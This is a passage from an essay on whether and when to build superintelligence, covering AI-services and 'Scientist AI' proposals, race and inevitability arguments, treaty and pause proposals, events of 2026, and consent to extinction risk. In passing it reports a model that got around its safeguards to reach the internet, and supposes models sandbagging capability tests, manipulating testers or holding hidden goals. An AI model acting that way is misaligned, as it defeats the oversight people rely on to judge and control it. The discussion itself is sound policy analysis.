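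Some of the people Karnofsky debated thought that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do this would probably ignore research on friendliness too, so the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

### Many services instead of one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) thinks that AI could improve recursively without any machine redesigning itself. AI research consists of many separate tasks, so one system could search for better algorithms while another tested them, and people could use the results to build the next generation of both. He expects this to lead to "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that can together do any task, including developing new services.

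Drexler's example of a safe service is translation. A superintelligent translator might need a deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it would still only turn one text into another, using limited time and computing power. He is also reassured by the orthogonality thesis, because it implies that a superhuman intelligence can have a small, limited goal. Seizing resources would get in the way of a short task. He adds that people could automate medical research without first defining human welfare. A service that designed drugs would therefore avoid much of Keiper and Schulman's objection that no machine can fully resolve ethical questions.

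Drexler thinks people would not have to give up much speed. He argues that basic research on algorithms could go quickly with little human guidance, because people could concentrate on supervising the applications that act in the world. Developers have to consult users about those applications anyway to make them useful. But a fault in a basic algorithm could spread to thousands of services before anyone noticed it. Drexler admits that services could also help criminals or help someone build a dangerous agent. He also admits that researchers need to study how to keep a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

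Eric Drexler sees little reason for anyone to build a self-transforming agent once AI services can do everything useful. One critic replied online that an agent told simply to make money, with hardly any supervision, would be extremely valuable to its owner. Both could be right, since such an agent could make its owner rich even if society didn't need it.

### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, wants to build a system that understands the world but does not try to change it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system "Scientist AI". One part would form theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would keep no memory between questions. People could also tell it to assume that its answer would not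 affect the world, so that it would not make a prediction come true by announcing it.

Such a system could still plan experiments. It would start with several theories that fit the data and look for the experiment most likely to show which was right. People would run the experiment and add the result to the data, and the cycle would repeat. For example, suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely, so that one bit of information would settle which is true. If the first theory predicts that a drug will help 90% of patients and the second predicts 10%, treating one patient yields about 0.53 bits on average. If both predict that it will help half of them, treating a patient yields no information about which theory is true.

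Bengio and colleagues think the system would be unlikely to acquire hidden goals, because it would favour theories with short descriptions. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves the probability the system initially gives it, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. This calculation applies to an ideal reasoner, which a real neural network can only approximate, and they say the risk of hidden goals needs more research. Their paper is a plan for building such a system and does not test a finished one.

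Anyone who had a Scientist AI could turn it into an agent by repeatedly feeding its answers back to it along with new observations. Bengio and colleagues also concede that people may one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one, because treaties can only reduce that danger. They would ask the Scientist AI whether such an agent is possible and, if so, how to build it. Their proposal could supply cures without an agent, but it might only postpone the decision about whether to build a superintelligent one.

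In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly intelligent, able to do almost any task and able to act on their own. He would forbid combining all three and have people build powerful tools instead. This would allow a system that was superhuman at designing drugs but could do nothing else. But the limit would be easy to cross, because a company that already has a capable general-purpose model needs only to let it act on its own.

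### Making people smarter first

People might find it easier to control a superintelligent machine if they were superintelligent too. In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Cortese (2014) proposes that a self-improving machine should raise human intelligence each time it raises its own. At every step, it would test whether people were still roughly its equals, then find a way to improve their brains before continuing. He objects to any single agent, even a friendly one, deciding humanity's fate, and thinks superintelligence would be safe only if everyone had it.

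Cortese acknowledges that machines can change themselves more easily than people can. A program only has to rewrite its software, but people would need to know what to change in the brain and how to change it physically. Someone whose brain changed too quickly might also stop being the same person. If each improvement took ten years to develop, test and offer to everyone, ten rounds would take a century, and most of the advantage of speed would be lost.

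Cortese's machine would have to keep, through every redesign, the goal of improving people before it improved itself, although he thinks his plan avoids the need for such a lasting goal. People would also be letting the machine alter their brains before they knew whether they could trust it.

As Bostrom describes their 2025 proposals, Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration banning advanced AI, but they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest first genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to guide the world through the transition to superintelligence.

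Such a team would need time to grow up. If that took 25 years, about 1.5 billion people, or 19% of everyone now alive, would die in the meantime at today's rate. The wait could still be well worth it for someone who thinks that launching now would carry a 95% risk of killing everyone. If the team cut that risk to 50%, about 40% of people now alive could expect to survive both the wait and the launch, compared with 5% if the launch happened now. The plan is much less attractive to someone who thinks that the risk is already 10%. It also assumes that the team would use its intelligence to make the machine safer, but the team could equally use it to build a dangerous machine sooner.

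### If people live longer before the launch

Bengio and colleagues call predicting how proteins fold the best-known success of AI in science, and cite it as evidence that scientific progress does not always require agents. The program predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which can help researchers look for drugs. But researchers must still develop the treatments, and only treatments that reach patients can reduce the number of deaths during a delay.

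If such treatments came, they would affect when to launch more than whether to launch at all. Suppose they doubled people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80. In Bostrom's simplest model, the highest risk worth taking would fall only from 97% to 94%, because a successful launch would still offer a life expectancy of 1,400 years. But if the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait before launching would grow from 9.4 years to about 15, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to 10%. If medicine raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the best wait would be about 24 years and the risk at launch about 4%.

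Bostrom considers a more extreme change in which, as soon as the machine is ready, the death rate falls to the level he expects after a successful launch. Life expectancy would then be 1,400 years with or without superintelligence. In his simplest model, no risk would be worth taking just to live longer, but a life twice as good could still justify a risk of up to 50%.

The table gives his results for the scenario in which the machine already exists and safety research starts quickly and then slows. For these results, he assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good.

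| Death rate before launch | Discount rate | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 a year | 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 in 1,400 a year | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
| 1 in 1,400 a year | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

When the risk starts at 50%, the lower death rate alone adds five years to the best wait and reduces the risk at launch from 26% to 20%. Halving the discount rate as well, so that people are less impatient, adds another 8.6 years and reduces the risk to 17%. In this model, even people who hardly ever died would accept about a one-in-six chance of extinction, because by the time they launch, safety research is cutting the remaining risk by only 2% a year and they are impatient for the better life.

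Even before the death rate fell, people could have reason to delay launching the machine. Bostrom imagines them becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to launch in 50 years, when the machine would be much safer. Waiting would mean five years at today's risk of death and 45 at a tenth of it, which is equivalent to only 9.5 years at today's risk.

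Bostrom thinks a large fall in death rates is unlikely soon, but more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. One reader complained online that Bostrom never estimates the chance of such a fall in the next 20 to 40 years, although he admits it could considerably delay the best launch date. Bostrom replied but gave no figures. He usually assumes people have 40 more years to live, based on today's life expectancy, so anyone who expects safer kinds of AI to improve medicine should assume a higher number and plan on a longer wait before launch.

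## Whether anyone can be stopped from building it

Working out the best year to launch a superintelligence is useful only if someone can choose the year. Many of the people building AI think nobody can. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that he has also indicated he joined the race because it would happen without him. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei calls the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable".

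### If we don't, someone else will

The argument from inevitability has two premises.

1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not we do.
2. It is more likely to be friendly if we take part.

Therefore, we ought to take part.

The number of possible builders supports the first premise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on AI with general human abilities, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When many groups can each act alone, the least cautious one decides for everyone, which philosophers call the "unilateralist's curse". If each of the 72 had a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 52%. But few of those projects could afford the computers that the leading companies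 use.

The argument works only if staying out would not make the machine less likely to be built and joining would make it more likely to be friendly. Let *a* again be the chance that anyone builds the machine and *p* the chance that it is friendly if someone does. A friendly machine scores +100, an unfriendly one −400, and no machine 0. Suppose *a* is 0.9 whatever a careful company does. Its rivals would make a friendly machine 60% of the time, and the careful company would do so 80% of the time. If it joins, it has a one-in-four chance of finishing first. Joining then raises *p* from 0.6 to 0.65 and the expected value from −90 to −67.5. The company is therefore right to join, but because both figures are negative, it would be better if nobody built the machine.

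Suppose staying out would lower *a* from 0.9 to 0.6, perhaps because investors and talented staff would lose interest. Staying out then has an expected value of −60, which is better than joining. Or suppose a new competitor makes the others hurry, and their chance of making a friendly machine drops from 60% to 50%. Then *p* falls to 0.575 and the expected value to about −101, so the company does harm by joining even though it is the most careful. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to have this kind of effect, because it leaves less time and money for safety research and makes rivals more secretive.

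The first premise can also hold for each company individually without holding for all of them together. If five companies can build the machine, each can honestly say that the other four would carry on without it, but it doesn't follow that anyone would build it if all five stopped. A company that sincerely relies on the argument should therefore want a rule that stops everyone, since on these scores it would prefer no machine at all. If it lobbies against such rules, it helps the others carry on, which is its own excuse for building the machine.

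### How Yudkowsky changed sides

In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that if humanity survived another thousand years, someone would eventually alter human brains or create an AI, whatever safeguards were in place, and that in a million years even evolution would produce superintelligence. He concluded that humanity's best chance of survival was to reach superintelligence as fast as possible. But even if superintelligence is bound to arrive within a thousand years, it need not arrive within ten, so its inevitability is a poor reason to hurry.

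He opposed banning or even regulating nanotechnology, the superweapon he feared, because rogue states and terrorists would develop it anyway. He argued that refusing to develop nuclear weapons could likewise have handed victory to Hitler or Stalin. He also thought that fear of technology spreads, so a law against nanotechnology would lead to laws against AI. He said that suppressing technologies to control the future was "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". His one exception was that governments should stop dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons from spreading once they existed.

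By 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky had nearly reversed his position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding would cause human extinction.

His estimate of *p* changed more than any other premise. In 2001 he expected friendliness to be a small part of the programming work, but he now thinks present methods are almost certain to fail. This undermines two of his old arguments. He had argued that a launch would save people like his grandparents from dying of old age, but it would not if it killed everyone. He had also argued that a ban would leave the machine to worse people, but who builds it hardly matters if it will kill everyone regardless.

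If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, even rogue states have a reason to obey the ban. Suppose a government uses the scores of +100 and −400 to decide whether to build the machine in secret while everyone else holds back. It would expect to gain by cheating only if it thought *p* was above 0.8. A government that agrees with Yudkowsky would not cheat, but one that considers him an alarmist might. His ban therefore requires persuading nearly every government or catching the rest.

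As Bostrom reads him, Yudkowsky still wants superintelligence eventually. He seems to have changed his mind about how and when to build it, but not about whether a friendly one would be good. People who would refuse even a friendly superintelligence could support his ban, but they would oppose him once someone had worked out how to build one safely.

### Giving up a technology

In the same year that Yudkowsky's *Principles* appeared, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued for relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His essay in Wired magazine, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, dealt with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, including robots more intelligent than people. He thought these technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products might copy themselves, and because a small group might be able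 to make them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large factories.

Joy knew that people would call this impossible, and he pointed to biological weapons as a precedent. The United States gave them up on its own, and an international convention banning them followed in 1972. He wanted a similar agreement for the new technologies, with much more intrusive inspections. He also wanted a code of ethics under which scientists would refuse to do dangerous work and report those who did it.

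This precedent supports both sides. Most countries have done without biological weapons for half a century, so governments can give up a technology that might help them win a war. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which the convention had no inspectors to find. Biological weapons are also less tempting than superintelligence, because they might infect the side that used them and they lack peaceful benefits, whereas superintelligence might cure diseases such as cancer.

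Joy was alarmed by technology that requires only knowledge to build, but such technology is hard to police, which was the main weakness of his proposal. So far, training a leading AI model has also required thousands of costly, specialised chips, which makes advanced AI easier to control than Joy feared.

### What a treaty would have to control

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement in November 2025 that relies on those chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and be the first members of its governing council. The coalition would limit how many arithmetic operations anyone could use to train a model.

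| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed freely |

The upper limit on training is lower than the amount of computation companies had already used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so under the limit nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing AI.

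Governments would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a hidden set of 16 would reach the lower limit in about two weeks but would take four years to reach the upper one.

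Better algorithms would weaken these limits by letting developers get more ability from the same number of operations. If improvements halved the computing needed every year, then ten years from now a run at the upper limit would achieve as much as one a thousand times larger does today. The draft therefore also forbids research that advances towards superintelligence, and inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. This ban is much harder to enforce than the computing limits, since researchers can work on algorithms with pencil and paper. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available computers. If they are right, a treaty could delay superintelligence for years or decades, but preventing it permanently would require increasingly intrusive policing.

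A delay may be all that safety research needs. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the agreement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Suppose launching now carries a 50% risk of killing everyone, and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. A six-month delay would lower the risk to about 47%, and a two-year delay to about 40%. At today's death rate, about 31 million people would die during those six months, but the lower risk would save about 205 million on average. These benefits depend on people using the time for safety research, and on whoever catches up adopting the results.

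Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, end America's lead, hurt industry and perhaps expose secrets to inspectors. It could also make authoritarian rule easier, although they think the present course is worse in that respect. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

Opponents of a halt often say that China would never stop. President Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They acknowledge that this evidence covers only what China says and does in public, so it cannot rule out a secret programme. The evidence still matters, because China might start racing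 if it became convinced that the United States was. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one, though Germany never came close.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build superintelligence, because a large lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and use the time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States finished, that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States, and that a government set on dominance might never use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner's plan also gives China a reason to hurry, which would shrink the lead it depends on.

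### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several concern the campaign. For example, if nobody listens to the warnings and no disaster follows, people may ignore the next warning. Governments might also respond with rules that add paperwork without improving safety. These are good reasons to campaign carefully, but hardly reasons to oppose a well-designed pause.

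Some of the dangers on Bostrom's list also exclude each other. For example, a pause that collapses because countries cheat cannot become a permanent ban. Bostrom gives no probabilities, and a critic of AI could write an equally long list of ways going ahead might end badly. Still, a few of the dangers he lists are serious.

One risk of a pause is a sudden leap when it ends. If governments stop large training runs while chips and algorithms keep improving, developers will have far more to work with afterwards. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same budget would buy 32 times as much after a ten-year pause. AI might then advance in a single jump that gave people no chance to learn from the stages in between. This is a strong objection to a pause that limits only training. It is weaker against the MIRI draft, which also limits research on algorithms. Governments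 that still controlled the chips could also raise the limit in steps.

A second danger is that the work might move to worse places. Less scrupulous developers could take over from those who obeyed a ban. If a national ban exempted military work, AI research could move from companies to armies, which would face less public scrutiny and be more interested in weapons. Bostrom thinks this would also make it easier for someone to use AI to seize power. The remedy is an agreement that covers armies and is enforced everywhere, but such an agreement increases a third danger.

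A ban enforced everywhere would leave people nowhere to resume building superintelligence if the ban turned out to be a mistake. A temporary ban might become permanent, and officials with power over every large computer could use that power to support a tyranny. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding "not today". He thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, but he worries more about a single international body that could set the date as it liked. A treaty that lapsed unless governments renewed it would reduce this danger, but Yudkowsky and Soares propose one with no end date.

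Bostrom worries least about a pause by whichever developer is ahead. That developer could use its lead to take extra precautions without any new law, and the pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. But he wrote that nobody could tell who was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were level, he suggests, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. This would be a much smaller step than the MIRI treaty and would provide less time, but it would be easier to agree on and to end.

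### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI research might soon run faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and political means to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those means, but did not ask for a pause. One signatory added that a bad implementation could make things worse.

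Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the most advanced AI work seemed "sort of paused" by August. He compared the companies to racing drivers slowing behind a safety car, but pointed out that the companies had no formal agreement, unlike the drivers, who have a rule against overtaking.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, and committed Anthropic to the first. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours that day. The companies were evidently not resigned to racing, since they agreed so quickly, but they give up nothing by endorsing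 a slower pace until they actually slow down.

That month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company said it had lost ground to competitors because of the pause, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The pause is good evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop. But OpenAI was responding to a failure it had just seen, so we can infer little from the pause about what a company would do if its models seemed to behave well.

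Governments did less. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments would need such talks before agreeing to a treaty, but the talks do not commit either government to train fewer or smaller models.

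On 30 November Anthropic announced it would put off training its next large model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company was moving more than a hundred employees to safety, security and related work, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, so it was asking new investors to accept a slower schedule. But smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time.

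Six weeks is very short compared with the decades MIRI's researchers have in mind. If the risk of a launch started at 50% and fell by a tenth of its value each year, a six-week delay would lower it to about 49.4%, and only if every other company waited too.

Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the state of the art and using it in research to make future models more capable. A fixed wait matters more as the rounds of self-improvement get shorter. If the rounds take 12 months, then six, then three and so on, a hundred of them fit into 24 months, and adding two weeks to each would stretch the total to nearly six years. But the first ten rounds, which would already make the system about a thousand times faster, would take about 29 months instead of 24. To control these early rounds, the company would need a much longer wait, and its rivals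 would have to adopt it too.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded the same day with a proposal to limit how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before crossing each threshold. They argued that even an AI designed to obey people could become hard to control if nobody understood its decisions. Their proposal addresses the danger more directly than a limit on computing, but it would be harder to enforce. An inspector can estimate how many operations a training run used, but would need an agreed test to measure how far a machine had surpassed people. The machine might also deliberately do badly on that test.

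Both companies want rules that bind their competitors. OpenAI asked for common standards so that companies that take time over safety don't lose out to faster ones. Amodei said voluntary measures were not enough and only a law could ensure widespread compliance. He wants companies to assess risks before each training run and before release, and he wants a regulator that can block dangerous models. Leading companies could benefit from rules that make it harder for newcomers to catch up, so their support does not prove they are selfless. But if the United States and China both passed and enforced such laws, those companies would find it much harder to justify building superintelligence by saying that someone else would build it.

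## Who may take the risk for everyone

A company that can't justify the risk by pointing to its rivals has to justify it on its merits, and a good chance of success might not be enough. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in fifty if the patient knows the risk and agrees, but not if the patient refuses, even if the operation would probably help. A developer who launches a superintelligence puts eight billion people at risk, nearly all of them without their consent.

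### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to rise. The driver asks whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5. Nobody knew the probability that the model would cause a catastrophe, far more was at stake than in the taxi, and Altman had asked almost nobody's permission. Häggström thinks each of these differences gave Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

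Five minutes is such a small gain that jumping would be foolish even if everyone in the car agreed to it. To see what consent adds, suppose one passenger is having a heart attack, and reaching the hospital five minutes sooner would raise his chance of survival by ten percentage points. With four people in the car, the jump now saves 0.1 lives on average and loses at most 0.04, but the two healthy passengers would run the risk and gain nothing. If they say no, it is hard to see what right the driver has to jump anyway.

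Scientists have taken a risk of this kind before. In the 1940s, some physicists working on the atomic bomb wondered whether the first test would start a chain reaction that burned the atmosphere and ended life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945. Häggström's reference list dates the report to 1946, so it may not record exactly how sure they were at the time of the test. He finds a similar caution in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that the risk needed more research, and released the model.

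The risk from AI is in one respect harder to judge than the risk that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The physics of ignition doesn't change, so physicists did not have to worry about it again with each similar test. Each new AI model is a different system, so the previous model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of how the next will behave.

### The Faust parameter

No activity is free of risk. Häggström would not object to a 10⁻³⁰ chance that a new model ends civilisation, since he probably takes a larger risk whenever he crosses a street. He hesitates at one in a million, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, a great many for a single product. But he doesn't reject the risk on that calculation alone, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses.

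In February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2%. About two weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he distinguished the risk he would accept from the risk he expected. He put the expected risk at about 2% too, and thought the AI race was about as likely, or perhaps more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity. Häggström uses "Faust parameter" more broadly, for the highest chance of extinction at which someone would still let AI development continue.

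Two per cent of eight billion people is 160 million, roughly as many as now die in two and a half years. Häggström doesn't name his own limit, but he puts it far below the present risk, which he judges to be above 10%. He reports that in a 2023 interview Amodei put the risk at 10% to 25%, at least five times Aaronson's limit of 2%. People can dispute such estimates, and Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

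A mountaineer can decide how much risk to take with her own life, but nobody can accept a risk of extinction only for themselves. Suppose three people would accept at most a 5%, a 2% and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from launching a superintelligence. If any of them may launch it alone, the limit is 5%. If each has a veto, the limit is one in a million, and if they decide by majority vote, it is 2%. People therefore have to settle who decides before they can settle how much risk is acceptable.

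Häggström also warns against applying the limit to one release at a time. If companies accept a 2% risk of extinction with each new model, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, even though no single release exceeds the limit. To keep the total risk at 2%, each of the 35 releases could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, and all the companies would have to share the 2%.

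This calculation treats the risks as independent. If all the danger came from one flaw that every model shared, and there was a 2% chance the flaw existed, the total risk would stay at 2% however many releases followed. But new models have new abilities, so companies can't assume that all the danger comes from one shared flaw.

### A veto for everyone, or for no one

In medicine, informed consent means that patients know the risks and can refuse. Surgeons can tell a patient how earlier operations went, but nobody has launched a superintelligence, so nobody could give the public a reliable estimate of the risk. Testing a system to learn the risk is itself risky. Häggström points out that a company has to run a model before it can test it, and that a model good at manipulating people could begin by manipulating the testers. In 2026, AI systems undergoing tests affected outside organisations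 that had not agreed to take part.

The right to refuse is even harder to provide. A patient can decline an operation without stopping the surgeon from treating someone else, but nobody can opt out of the launch of a superintelligence unless its makers call it off for everyone. Häggström reports that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described this dilemma in 2006. If everyone has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead, and the technological progress that made the world richer would stop. If people have no veto, some will face the risk without having agreed, and Hansson thinks it wrong to call that informed consent. Even if each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that all would agree would be about 0.03%.

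People impose risks on one another without asking. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and power stations pollute the air of people who never voted for them. These risks are easier to defend because most are small, the people who bear them usually benefit from transport and electricity too, and a country can change its rules after an accident. The makers of a superintelligence could share its benefits, but a 2% risk of death is not small, and after extinction nobody would be left to change the rules.

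Some critics ask who gave AI companies the right to release language models on an unsuspecting world. Aaronson replies that one could ask the same about the people who introduced the printing press, cars and the internet. He also asks what right anyone would have to take the models away now. His reply is fair for the chatbots he was writing about, which had killed nobody as far as he knew. It is less convincing for superintelligence, because a mistake in building it could end the human race, which was never a risk with the printing press.

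### What could stand in for consent

Häggström agrees that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He asks for at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and in his 2025 paper he wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. A majority vote would be far better than a decision by a few company heads. But voters usually accept defeat because they can try again at the next election, and there would be no next election after a failed launch. No existing election includes everyone at risk, either. Americans, for example, are about 4% of the world's population.

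The public would also do better to vote before anyone has an AI that can persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that someone might build such a system. Consent would then count for little, and they suggest it might be valid only if the person giving it had a qualified AI adviser.

Bostrom and colleagues also propose standards of fairness. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk, so she should also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They call this "universal benefit", and a rich enough world could easily afford it. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output would give everyone $40,000 a year. At that level of wealth, they argue, whether the rich are generous at all matters more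 than how generous they are.

Sharing the benefits makes the gamble fairer, but it can't replace permission from the people put at risk. A man who secretly bets his neighbour's savings on a horse has wronged her, even if he gives her all the winnings.

Courts often make people pay for the harm they cause, but nobody can compensate the dead, and extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers would consider compensating people for being put at risk, whether or not the harm occurs. They warn against applying it in a way that discourages useful innovation.

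No developer could pay everyone in advance for the risk of building a superintelligence. Suppose a person would want $1,000 to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death. At that rate, they would want $200,000 to accept a 2% chance, and paying eight billion people that much would cost $1,600 trillion, about 20 times the world's output in 2017. A developer could only promise to pay if the machine succeeded, and people would have to trust the developer to keep that promise once it controlled a superintelligence.

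Another approach is to ask what people would agree to if they did not know who they would be. The philosopher John Rawls called this thought experiment the "veil of ignorance". Bostrom and colleagues think people today are partly behind such a veil, because nobody is sure who will build superintelligence, or where. Most people would rather have a secure income than gamble on a fortune, and would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten people's lives. They therefore have reason to agree now to share the gains and the power.

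That is a good case for a sharing agreement, but people could sign one and still disagree about the launch. Someone who cared only about living longer might accept the large risks in Bostrom's later calculations, while someone who might turn out to belong to a future generation would want much smaller ones. Hypothetical consent is also usually a last resort. Surgeons rely on it when a patient is unconscious, but most people alive today could answer for themselves.

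In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the right to life in international human rights law obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how likely it is. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. They acknowledge that the principle's exact legal meaning is still disputed. If they are right, governments must not leave the decision to take this risk to companies, even when voters don't object.

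### The people who die waiting

Refusing to build superintelligence also harms people who haven't agreed to it. About 62 million people die each year without having been asked whether they would rather wait for a safer launch. An 80-year-old woman with cancer could object that healthy voters were sacrificing her for their own safety. Bostrom and colleagues accept that people who care about their own survival may want superintelligence early enough to benefit from it.

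If letting someone die is just as bad as exposing someone to death, only the number of deaths matters. Waiting more than about two and a half years to remove a 2% risk of killing everyone would then lose more lives than it saved, provided the superintelligence could have saved everyone who died in the meantime.

Most people see a moral difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it. A doctor may not kill one patient to give the organs to five others, even though the five will die if he doesn't. By the same reasoning, people who decline to build a superintelligence only fail to prevent deaths from disease, while people who launch one create a new danger.

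A ban is harder to defend in this way because the government is actively stopping a company from building. We would blame guards who kept a lifeboat from reaching drowning people. But if launching the lifeboat might sink every other boat in the harbour, the guards would be protecting people who had not agreed to risk their lives for the rescue. The drowning people have a strong claim to help, but not to help that seriously endangers everyone else against their will. Similarly, the woman with cancer may agree to an experimental treatment that could kill her, but she can't agree on behalf of everyone else in the hospital to one that could also kill them.

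Letting people die therefore differs from exposing them to death here, but how much the difference matters depends on the size of the risk. It would be wrong to let ten people drown to spare the other boats a one-in-a-billion chance of sinking. Voters who choose to wait also owe the sick a serious effort to find cures by safer means. They can't compensate those who die waiting, just as a developer couldn't compensate the victims of a failed launch.

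Aaronson offers the campaign against nuclear power as a warning. Activists in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were protecting the world, but in his view they made it burn more fossil fuel and so helped cause today's climate crisis. The people who suffer from that crisis did not agree to it either. The example is a good reason not to assume that refusing a technology is safe. But countries could survive a reactor accident and learn from it, so opponents of nuclear power had less reason for caution than opponents of superintelligence have.

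### What people say they want

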